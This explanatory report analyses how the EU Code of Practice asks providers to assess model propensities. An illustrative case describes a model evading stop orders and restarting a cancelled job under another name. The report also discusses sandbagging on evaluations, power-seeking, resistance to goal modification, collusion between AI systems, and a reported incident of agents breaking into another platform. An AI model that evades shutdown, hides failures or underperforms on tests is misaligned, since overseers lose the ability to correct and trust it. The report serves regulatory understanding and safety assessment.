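# Model propensities in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: what providers must assess and answer for

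## What is the Code of Practice, and what does it mean by a model's propensities?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that helps companies offering large AI models in the European Union meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from developers, civil society groups and academics, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security Chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

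That last chapter covers propensities, and this report calls it the Code unless another chapter is named. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments in this chapter for the companies that sign, from writing a risk-management framework to reporting serious incidents. Several of the commitments require signatories to consider what their model is inclined to do as well as what it can do.

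### The model and the system

The Act distinguishes AI systems from the general-purpose AI models inside them. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online copy of the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a model of "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can integrate into many different products. ChatGPT is a system that includes a chat window, standing instructions, a search tool and an account page. The model is the trained network that produces its answers.

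Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model and sells access to it online. A second firm, which writes marketing copy for the financial industry, fine-tunes the model by training it further on several thousand successful sales letters. A bank then builds a customer assistant on the firm's version. It writes the assistant's instructions, connects it to the bank's product data and gives it a tool for sending email.

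The laboratory is the provider, which Article 3 defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, online access, downloads, cloud services and integration into an application all count as placing a model on the market. The rule also covers companies outside the EU, so a laboratory in California that sells access to customers in Milan is a provider.

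The marketing firm is a downstream modifier, a term Article 3 does not define. The term comes from the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 (the Guidelines) and also appears in the Code. The Commission does not treat every fine-tuned model as a new model. A modifier takes on a provider's duties only when its change is large, which by default means that the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

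The bank is an integrator. The Act's term is "downstream provider", meaning the provider of an AI system that integrates a model. This can be confusing because it applies the word "provider" to two companies with very different duties. The definition also covers cases where the model and the system come from the same company, so a laboratory that runs its own chatbot on its own model is both a provider and an integrator. The best-known developers are usually in this position.

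The Code covers the laboratory's side of this arrangement. One of its opening recitals limits the chapter to providers of the most advanced models and excludes AI systems. Under the same recital, those providers should still consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, the software that others will build with the model. The laboratory also keeps its duties when its model is inside someone else's product, because Recital 114 of the Act, which explains the purpose of these duties, applies them whether the provider offers the model on its own or embedded in a system.

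### Systemic risk and Article 55

Most general-purpose models fall outside the Code. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as many, and the duties behind the Code apply only to models that pose systemic risk. The Commission is currently reviewing the 10^25 threshold.

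Training compute is only a proxy for the legal test, which is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Because compute is a rather crude measure of them, the Commission may also designate a model individually. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's edition of this part of the Act, lists the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. A provider whose model meets the test must notify the Commission, and a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask it to reconsider.

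The European Commission describes systemic risk in plain language as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The statutory definition mentions capabilities but not propensities. Under it, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities; it must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights; and it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model into the products that run on it.

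The Code's treatment of propensities stems from Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets four extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources". They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act does not specify what counts as a source, but the Code provides a list that includes propensities alongside capabilities. The Code therefore treats a propensity as something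 that can give rise to a systemic risk, alone or in combination with other factors.

### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is published. Providers that comply with such a standard receive a "presumption of conformity", as far as the standard covers the duty in question. This term from EU product law means that the authorities start by assuming that the company is complying with the law. Signing the Code does not create this presumption, though commentators sometimes say it does. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

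Article 56, which governs how codes are drawn up, does not create a presumption of compliance either. It empowers the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117* also describes this power, but states only that providers can rely on codes "to demonstrate compliance". The Code's first stated objective is to offer a guide for demonstrating compliance, while recognising that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The word "presumed" appears once in the body of the chapter, in Measure 8.1, under which a signatory that divides responsibility for risk among its managers and board in a particular way counts as having fulfilled that measure. That presumption does not extend to compliance with the Act.

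A laboratory that follows the Code fully has good evidence that it complies with Article 55, but the Commission can still find that it fell short. Signing does change how the Commission supervises a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and will trust them more because their measures are visible. A provider that doesn't sign has to report its measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. These differences give providers a real incentive to sign. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office is to review the text at least every two years.

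The European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, confirmed that the Code of Practice is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. By September 2026 it had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller firms. One company, Elon Musk's xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either.

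The Safety and Security Chapter's duties on propensities do not currently apply to most of the 21 companies on the list. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, that they had some 5 to 15 providers in mind. A company that has no model with systemic risk and plans none may still sign the chapter, but it must then specify which of its models it will hold to the measures.

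The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Code appeared. New models have had to comply since then, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls began only on 2 August 2026. The AI Office also said that it would not necessarily hold it against early signatories if they had not put every commitment into practice straight after signing. Providers who documented their models' propensities in the Code's first year therefore did so without the threat of a sanction.

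### Capability, propensity, affordance

The Code's glossary defines terms such as "deception", "near miss" and "including", but not capability, propensity or affordance. Their meaning has to come from Appendix 1.3, which lists potential sources of systemic risk. The appendix gives fourteen examples of capabilities but no definition. It defines propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns" and gives ten examples, including hallucination and discriminatory bias. It lists affordances and "other systemic risk sources" under one heading, which covers access to tools and computing power as well as the release strategy, the number of users and the level of human oversight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the Code as directing providers to look beyond capabilities to these other sources of risk.

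The differences between the lists are clearest where the same subject appears in more than one. The list of capabilities includes the capability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", while the list of propensities includes a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, with manipulation and deception as the examples. Similarly, the capability to use tools is in the first list and access to tools is in the third.

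When told to write a letter falsely warning savers that their money is unsafe unless they move it to a new account, the laboratory's model produces one that would fool most readers. That is a capability, and testers find it by getting the model to do its best. The model's propensity is how often it tells such a falsehood when nobody has asked for one, for example when a customer only wants to know whether switching is worthwhile. Suppose it does so once in ten thousand conversations. The consequences depend on the model's affordances. In a bare chat window, the falsehood reaches one customer, who may well doubt it. In the bank's assistant, which has a mailing tool and perhaps a list of addresses, it could go out to every saver on the list before anyone at the bank has read it.

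Any one of these can change without the others. The marketing firm's pushy sales letters might raise the model's rate of unprompted falsehoods from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred without making it a better liar. If the bank takes away the mailing tool, the model will be as able and as inclined to deceive as before. A successor model might write far more convincing falsehoods but volunteer them less often, and a test of capability alone would show only the first change.

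The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which is a reason to treat capabilities, propensities and affordances separately. Roughly, capability limits how bad a single falsehood can be, propensity determines how often one occurs without anybody intending it, and affordances determine how widely it spreads. This division works less well when somebody intends the falsehood. If a fraudster is giving the instructions, the rate of unprompted lying hardly matters, and the provider needs to know whether the model tends to refuse. Refusing is also a tendency, and the Code's phrase "some behaviours or patterns" is wide enough to cover it, but a provider would need a different test to measure it.

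Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, and loss of control over a model. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Misleading one saver at one bank falls well short of that, but the same tendency in every product that runs on the laboratory's model might not.

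## What does the Code count as a propensity, and where did the list come from?

### The ten propensities

In Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues name ten propensities in a phrase each and define only lawlessness. The others need explaining, and the bank's assistant can serve as the example for most of them.

Three of the ten describe behaviour that a tester could observe in a single model. The best known is the tendency to "hallucinate", as when a saver asks about a fixed-term account and the model makes up an interest rate. The same entry covers producing misinformation and obscuring sources, for instance by presenting an advertisement as the bank's official terms. A model lacks performance reliability if it does a task well most of the time but sometimes does it badly for no visible reason. The entry on goals oddly combines "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification,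 and "power-seeking". A model resists goal modification if it continues with an objective after the people running it have changed it. It seeks power if it gathers more access, money or permissions than its task needs. Pursuing a goal is less obviously a fault, since people buy assistants to do that. The Code applies the word "harmful" only to the resistance, and it does not explain when pursuing a goal becomes a source of risk.

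Five others have to be judged against a standard from outside the model. Misalignment with human intent is a gap between what the model does and what people meant it to do, but the Code doesn't specify which people. If the bank instructs the assistant to steer savers towards its most expensive fund, an obedient model matches the bank's intent and probably not the saver's. Misalignment with human values is even vaguer, although the Code gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example, which ties it at least partly to law. Assessing the tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways requires a view of what counts as harm. For discriminatory bias, a tester can count how often the model recommends a loan to applicants with different surnames, but she needs a legal or ethical standard to decide which differences are discriminatory.

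Lawlessness means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that would bind a person in a similar position, or for the legally protected interests of the people affected. When a bank uses a model to advise savers, the law places duties on the bank and its staff but none on the model, so the definition has to compare the model with a person. A tester would have to work out what a human adviser must tell a saver before recommending a fund, and then check whether the model tells savers the same things.

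The last two propensities are "colluding" with other AI models or systems, and mis-coordination or conflict with them. Both require another AI system. Suppose the bank's assistant negotiates transfer fees with a rival bank's assistant. If the two settle into keeping fees high, although neither bank asked for that, they are colluding. If each keeps reversing the other's transfers, they are mis-coordinated. The laboratory wouldn't find either problem by testing its model alone, because the outcome depends as much on the rival's model. It is therefore a little strange to call either one an inclination of a model. The Code also lists interactions with other AI systems separately, among affordances and other sources of risk.

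The list in Appendix 1.3.2 is open, because the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set that can be added to. A provider that notices an eleventh tendency, such as flattering users by agreeing with whatever they believe, can't ignore it merely because the list omits it.

### From seven propensities to ten

The same thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote all three public drafts of the Code, and nine of them are the final chapter's named authors. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates to 14 November 2024, had seven entries under the heading "dangerous model propensities". The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in December with nine. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose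 AI Code of Practice* dates to 11 March 2025, also had nine.

| First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent and/or values | Misalignment with human intent and values | Misalignment with human intent or values | Two entries: human intent; human values (e.g. disregard for fundamental rights) |
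| Tendency to deceive | Tendency to "deceive" | Tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways | As in March |
| Confabulation | Tendency to "hallucinate" | As in December | Adds producing misinformation and obscuring sources |
| Bias | Discriminatory bias | As in December | As in December |
| Lack of reliability and security | As in November | Lack of performance reliability | As in March |
| None | Lawlessness | As in December | As in December |
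| "Goal-pursuing", resistance to goal modification, "power-seeking" | As in November | Resistance becomes "harmful" resistance | As in March |
| "Colluding" with other AI | As in November | As in November | As in November |
| None | Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI | As in December | As in December |

In November, the draft Code defined propensities as "model characteristics beyond capabilities that may cause systemic risk". The second draft dropped the word "dangerous" from the heading, and by the third the definition no longer mentioned systemic risk. It now refers neutrally to inclinations and tendencies. The idea of harm moved to the individual entries on deploying capabilities and resisting goal modification, which now cover only harmful forms of each.

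The rewording of the deception entry probably matters most. The earlier wording, a tendency to deceive, describes only something a model does, while a tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways presupposes a capability, which brings the entry closer to the Act's definition of systemic risk. The second draft added lawlessness and mis-coordination, and the accompanying note on changes gives no reason for either.

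The first draft required providers to sort dangerous propensities into tiers of severity, including at least one tier that would be intolerable without safeguards. From the second draft on, the tiers applied to risks instead of their sources, such as propensities, so a propensity could no longer be classed as intolerable in itself.

None of the drafts' lists of propensities mention that a propensity might vary with context. Context appears in a neighbouring list, headed "socio-technical context" at first and then "deployment context" and "contextual factors". Recitals in the first two drafts do acknowledge that providers can often assess a risk best by considering how companies could deploy the model in AI systems, but this concerns risks, not propensities. If anything, the third draft suggests that a model has the same propensities in every application, since one of its contextual factors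 is using a model for applications that do not match "its capabilities or propensities". The final text keeps this phrase.

### Objections from both sides

The second draft listed five risks that every signatory would have had to assess. One was large-scale, illegal discrimination, which the drafters described as a risk "from model propensities". No other mandatory risk in any version rests on propensities alone. In the third draft, they removed discrimination from the mandatory list and placed non-discrimination among further types of risk that providers might consider. They explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They thought other laws, including data-protection law and the Act's own rules on AI systems, dealt better with some of the serious risks they had removed.

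A week later the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, criticised the change. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the other laws leave a gap. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. A bank that builds a loan assistant on a biased model can do little about the model. The argument seems right, and it is a good reason for the laboratory to look for bias before the bank gets the model.

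CDT also disputes the premise that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against it. This supports CDT's argument less than it seems to, because the final Code treats growth with capability as only a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risk. The essential characteristic is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a prejudice that smaller models share to a lesser degree would not obviously qualify.

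Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues kept discriminatory bias as a propensity and kept non-discrimination among the examples signatories draw on when compiling possible risks. They also added the example about disregard for fundamental rights and a new capability, causing persistent and serious infringements of those rights. These look like small concessions to critics such as CDT.

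*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German Bundestag's lobby register that sides with model providers, pushes in the opposite direction and asks the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the mandatory list as well. It argues that manipulation is not specific to high-impact capabilities and depends heavily on how companies deploy a model. It adds that manipulative behaviour typically emerges once a model has been built into a product, where Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative techniques. The argument about deployment would apply to almost any propensity, since almost all of them appear only in particular settings. The drafters kept manipulation on the list but rewrote its definition.

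### Does a propensity need a dangerous capability behind it?

The Code treats propensities as "potential" sources of systemic risk, not as risks themselves. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory compiles a list of possible risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, analyses the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic. Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

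Article 55(1)(b) obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a narrow reading of that duty could exclude the assistant's invented interest rates. They might mislead a great many savers, but an older and weaker model makes up rates too, probably more often. On this reading, the risk is therefore not specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so it is not systemic. The same would apply to most bias and unreliability, and a propensity would count only if it accompanies a dangerous capability. The Code's drafters relied on much the same reasoning when they demoted discrimination.

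The AI Act gives some basis for including propensities. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources". Article 56 likewise expects a code to identify those sources where appropriate, and the Code does so by listing propensities next to capabilities. Recital 110 refers to problems of control relating to alignment with human intent and, as CDT points out, to harmful bias and discrimination, all of which are matters of what a model tends to do. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret the appendix, in cases of doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm, and a propensity bears directly on probability.

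"Their" refers to systemic risks, so the phrase extends what a provider must examine once such a risk exists, but does not create one. A recital can guide the reading of a definition but cannot replace it. The Code's rule of interpretation also mentions Article 3(65) alongside probability and severity, and that article defines systemic risk by reference to high-impact capabilities. A tendency to invent interest rates, on its own, therefore probably falls outside the duty.

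A risk can be specific to high-impact capabilities and still depend on a propensity, so the narrow reading is wrong if it treats capability as the only cause that matters. For example, a model might be able to run a bank's payments unsupervised for a week and tend to work around attempts to stop it. A weaker model with the same tendency would get stuck within minutes, so the risk is specific to the stronger one. But without the tendency, even a highly capable model would not pose this particular risk.

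CDT would prefer to drop the capability test, which it regards as a second hurdle for models that have already crossed the Act's threshold. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticize the Act itself. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or hallucination should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. They note that research on systemic risk in finance focuses on interactions, such as one bank's failure setting off others, rather than on the properties of a single institution. This point matters most for collusion and mis-coordination, where systems of modest ability could do damage together. But because they propose a broader approach as a reform, their criticism supports the narrow reading of the Act as it stands.

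The Code does not have final authority over what counts as a systemic risk. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that systemic risk must mean the same thing for every provider, whether or not it signs the Code, and that the list of risks might ultimately belong in the Office's own guidelines.

### How the four specified risks use propensities

Signatories cannot use the narrow reading to exclude the four specified risks, because Measure 2.1 requires them to identify all four whatever their own analysis shows. The definitions of these risks differ considerably in how much weight they give to propensities, and none uses the word "propensity".

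Two of the definitions, for cyber offence and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, concern "enabling" harm and give the same examples: a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increases the impact they can achieve. The harmful inclination in these cases is mostly the attacker's, and the relevant propensity is the model's tendency to refuse. The one exception, where unprompted conduct could count, is accidents. The second draft covered only weapons attacks in the chemical and biological category, and the third draft added accidents. A model that gives unreliable advice to people handling a pathogen could contribute to an accident without anyone intending harm.

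The definition of harmful manipulation has moved away from propensities. The third draft, from March, expressly included "the propensity of models to manipulate", and the accompanying guidance applied regardless of the developer's or deployer's intentions. The final version, from July, refers to enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, and its examples are capabilities for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. A model that pressured savers on a large scale without being asked would clearly have met the March definition. It fits the July definition less well, since "enabling" suggests that someone else is doing the distorting. The provider still has to consider the model's tendency to manipulate as a source of this risk, because the Code gives manipulation as an example of deploying capabilities in harmful ways.

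Propensities matter most for loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The wording changed in every version. The November draft had a single line about powerful autonomous models. The December draft renamed the risk "loss of human oversight" and mentioned a tendency to "deceive", and the March draft restored the old name and referred to both "capabilities and propensities". The final version lists eight possible sources of the risk. Self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models match entries on the Code's list of capabilities. Misalignment with human intent or values, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking are propensities.

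Deception, the eighth, is on both lists. The glossary's definition covers a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately under-performs, so a model with this propensity could look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, in the tests its provider uses to judge the risk.

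## What must a provider do about propensities before and after release?

Before a signatory places a model on the market, it must fully assess the model's systemic risks by identifying them, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. During development and after release, it must also run lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example when training reaches a certain amount of computing power or when more users gain access. The signatory describes this process in its Safety and Security Framework, a written policy that it must review at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think the policy no longer works. The Code's examples of such a reason include a model that has developed, or is likely to develop, "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities".

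METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a template Framework, based mainly on the Code, with placeholder sections for a company to fill in (METR, 2025). METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code and is not what METR would recommend without a regulatory requirement.

These duties bind only signatories. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet, and the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has deleted the Commission's power to give a code general validity. Even for signatories, only some of the provisions on propensities are mandatory.

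Suppose the laboratory that supplies the bank has trained a new model that can manage a company's computer systems unsupervised for hours. In early trials, an engineer notices that the model occasionally keeps working after being told to stop. Once, it finished a cancelled job by restarting it under a different name. This case and its numbers are illustrative.

### Identifying the risk and testing for it

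A provider must identify loss of control as a systemic risk even if its engineers have seen no sign of it, because it is one of the four risks that the Code specifies. The analysis of sources under Measure 2.1, where propensities formally enter the process, does not apply to these four risks. However, Measure 2.2 requires scenarios describing how each identified risk might materialise, and a loss-of-control scenario is hard to write without a propensity. A scenario for a chemical attack can begin with a person who wants to carry one out, but in a typical loss-of-control scenario nobody wants the outcome, so the scenario has to explain why the model continues when people try to stop it.

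Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code and co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, described the risk in a similar way in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes him as saying that people could lose control of a system if it had a goal they didn't intend, was able to act on that goal and ran in surroundings that didn't stop it. These conditions correspond closely to propensity, capability and affordance. Bengio said that a real system had met all three that summer. The panel was particularly concerned with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an internal cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

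The Code's definition of loss of control lists misalignment, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among its possible origins. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, so a set of scenarios that left out all three would be difficult to defend. Scenarios with causes other than the model's inclinations, such as a careless administrator or a malicious user who orders the model to resist shutdown, are also worth including.

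In the laboratory's main scenario, a customer uses the model to maintain servers for several electricity companies. Staff notice a faulty update and order the model to stop. The model moves the job to an account they aren't watching, and the update spreads faster than they can shut machines down.

Measure 3.2 then requires tests to assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Read literally, "and/or" lets a provider test for only one of the four. That may be reasonable for some risks. If a model lacks the chemistry knowledge to help someone make a weapon, its tendency to help hardly matters. But other parts of the measure narrow the choice. The methods must be appropriate for the model and the risk, and at least state of the art. They must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviours, the boundaries of the model's capabilities, or emergent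 properties. The suggested methods include simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad tendency in order to study it. A loss-of-control assessment that measured only capability would probably not meet these conditions.

The laboratory tests both capability and propensity. In the capability tests, the model completes more than half of the system-administration jobs that take a skilled person a working day, but few of those that take a week. To test propensity, the laboratory simulates 2,000 jobs in which an operator orders the model to stop halfway through. The model evades the order in six of them (0.3%).

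Under Measures 3.3 and 3.4, the laboratory must next identify the pathways to harm and estimate the harm's probability and severity. The estimates can be numbers, a matrix or labels such as "moderate". The laboratory expects its customers to issue about 100,000 stop orders a year, so an evasion rate of 0.3% implies about 300 evasions a year. It thinks staff would end almost all of them within minutes, but that a few could reach systems nobody can quickly shut down. It records the probability of large-scale harm as "unlikely" and the impact as "very high". Because the Code permits qualitative estimates, a company that had tested only capability could also have written "unlikely", but it would have had to guess the probability.

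### Setting tiers and deciding whether to release

Commitment 4 treats capability and propensity differently. For each systemic risk, Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define risk tiers in advance. It must base the tiers on the model's capabilities, and it may add propensities, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. The tiers must also be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached.

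A signatory may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four specified risks. Oddly, a signatory that judged large-scale discrimination to be systemic could base its acceptance criteria entirely on how often the model discriminates. But it has to define tiers by capability for loss of control, the specified risk that depends most on propensities.

Even if a signatory leaves propensities out of its tiers, its decision must take into account at least the information from its earlier analysis, including any test results on the model's propensities. The signatory must also add a safety margin that allows for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk. The Code's example is a capability that improves after the assessment, but the Code also lists propensities as a source of risk. The signatory must then justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable.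 If the model can do a lot of damage, that justification has to be based on how the model behaves, or on safeguards that would work even if it behaved badly.

The laboratory's Framework has three tiers for loss of control, based on the length of job that a model can complete unsupervised in at least half of its attempts: an hour, a working day or a working week. The new model is in Tier 2. The laboratory has also used the option to include propensities, so a Tier 2 model may be released only if its rate of evading stop orders, including the safety margin, is below 0.5%.

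The model's measured rate of 0.3% is below the limit, but it rests on only six evasions in 2,000 runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as about 0.65%. The laboratory doubles this figure to 1.3%, because customers' systems differ from its simulations and the model may behave better when it recognises a test. That is well over the limit, so the risk is not acceptable.

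Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting access to it or recalling it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The measure covers development and use as well as sale, so the signatory also has to consider its own staff's use of the model on internal systems.

The laboratory chose the 0.5% limit itself. With 100,000 stop orders a year, that limit would allow about 500 evasions. The Code doesn't set a limit and requires only that the laboratory justify the one it chose. The laboratory's model is an AI agent, a system that carries out complex tasks with little supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that giving providers extensive discretion could weaken the constraints on such systems.

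Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. This is too strong a claim about signatories, who must explain their acceptance criteria in the Framework and keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can request. It is a fairer criticism of how they test, since the laboratory stopped after 2,000 runs and no measure specifically requires it to explain why it didn't do 20,000.

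The laboratory might also argue that rival models ignore stop orders just as often, so releasing its own adds little risk. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that could support this argument, because they let a company relax its safeguards if others have already released similarly dangerous models. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that such clauses could apply only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements on evidence and procedure, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

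### Mitigating and reporting

Measure 5.1 lets the company choose its safeguards, provided they are appropriate and robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The only one of its eight examples that mentions propensities is filtering the training data to remove material that might produce undesirable ones, "such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". A chain of thought is the working that many models write out before they answer. It is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer, for instance if the model copies a result from an answer key and then writes a plausible calculation. A model trained on many such traces may learn to do the same, and the people supervising it then lose a useful way of seeing what it is doing.

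Filtering training data prevents a bad tendency from forming, but the company has to guess in advance which data will produce one. Fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests changes a tendency that already exists. Monitoring the model's outputs or limiting access to vetted users doesn't change the tendency but reduces the damage it can do.

The laboratory traces the evasions to training exercises that rewarded the model for finishing jobs even when the exercise included an order to stop. It replaces these exercises with ones that reward stopping and retrains the model. In 5,000 fresh simulations the model evades a stop order twice, a rate of 0.04%, and at the same confidence level the true rate is no higher than about 0.15%. For its safety margin, the laboratory triples this upper bound instead of doubling it as before, because training against a behaviour can make later instances harder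 to spot. Measure 7.3 gives this limitation as an example of what a signatory should report. The result is about 0.45%, just under the limit. The laboratory judges the risk acceptable and releases the model, at first only to vetted customers.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.1 requires the report to include a high-level description of the model's "architecture, capabilities, propensities, and affordances", and of how these differ from those of the company's other models on the market. Because this list ends in "and", a signatory that tested only capabilities under Measure 3.2 would still have to describe its model's propensities. This is the clearest duty on propensities in the Code, although a high-level description need not include any measured rates. Measure 7.3 separately requires the results of any tests relevant to understanding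 the risks.

Measure 7.1 also requires the provider to specify how it intends the model to operate. The specification must set out the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. It must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. Under the laboratory's specification, the model must stop whenever an authorised operator orders it to. An official can compare that with a description of the model's propensities to see how far the model falls short of what the provider intended. This makes misalignment with human intent fairly concrete, at least where the intent is the provider's.

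The official may have to wait for that description. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it needn't contain the material required by Measure 7.1. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office receives a description of its propensities.

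After release, signatories must monitor the model and update their report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting its risks. The Code gives a material change in propensities as one example. If a signatory's customers reported that the model was ignoring instructions to stop more often than it did in tests, the signatory would have to repeat the whole process.

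### The shorter route for similar models

Appendix 2 relaxes some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. If a model qualifies for a particular risk, the signatory does not have to get independent external evaluators to test it for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates otherwise required for its most capable models.

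The comparison requires a safe reference model, which is either a model that has been through the full process, with a report to the AI Office, or one that was on the market before the Code was published. The signatory must have enough insight into the reference model's characteristics, including its propensities, and must have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Under the Code, a signatory is presumed to have this insight into its own models, so it could use one from early 2025 as a reference even if it had never measured that model's propensities.

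Suppose the laboratory later develops a cheaper model that is no more capable than the one it has just released but is more deceptive, falsely telling the operator that a failed job went well five times as often. Whether the new model qualifies for the shorter route on loss of control depends mostly on whether the laboratory has noticed this increase in deception.

| Condition for being "similarly safe or safer" | If the laboratory has measured the deception | If it hasn't |
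|---|---|---|
| It foresees no materially different risk scenario | Probably not met, since false reports could hide a failure from the operator | Probably met |
| Scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher, apart from negligible differences | Met, if the benchmarks measure capability | Met |
| No known difference, including in propensities, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk | Not met | Met, unless it has other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher |

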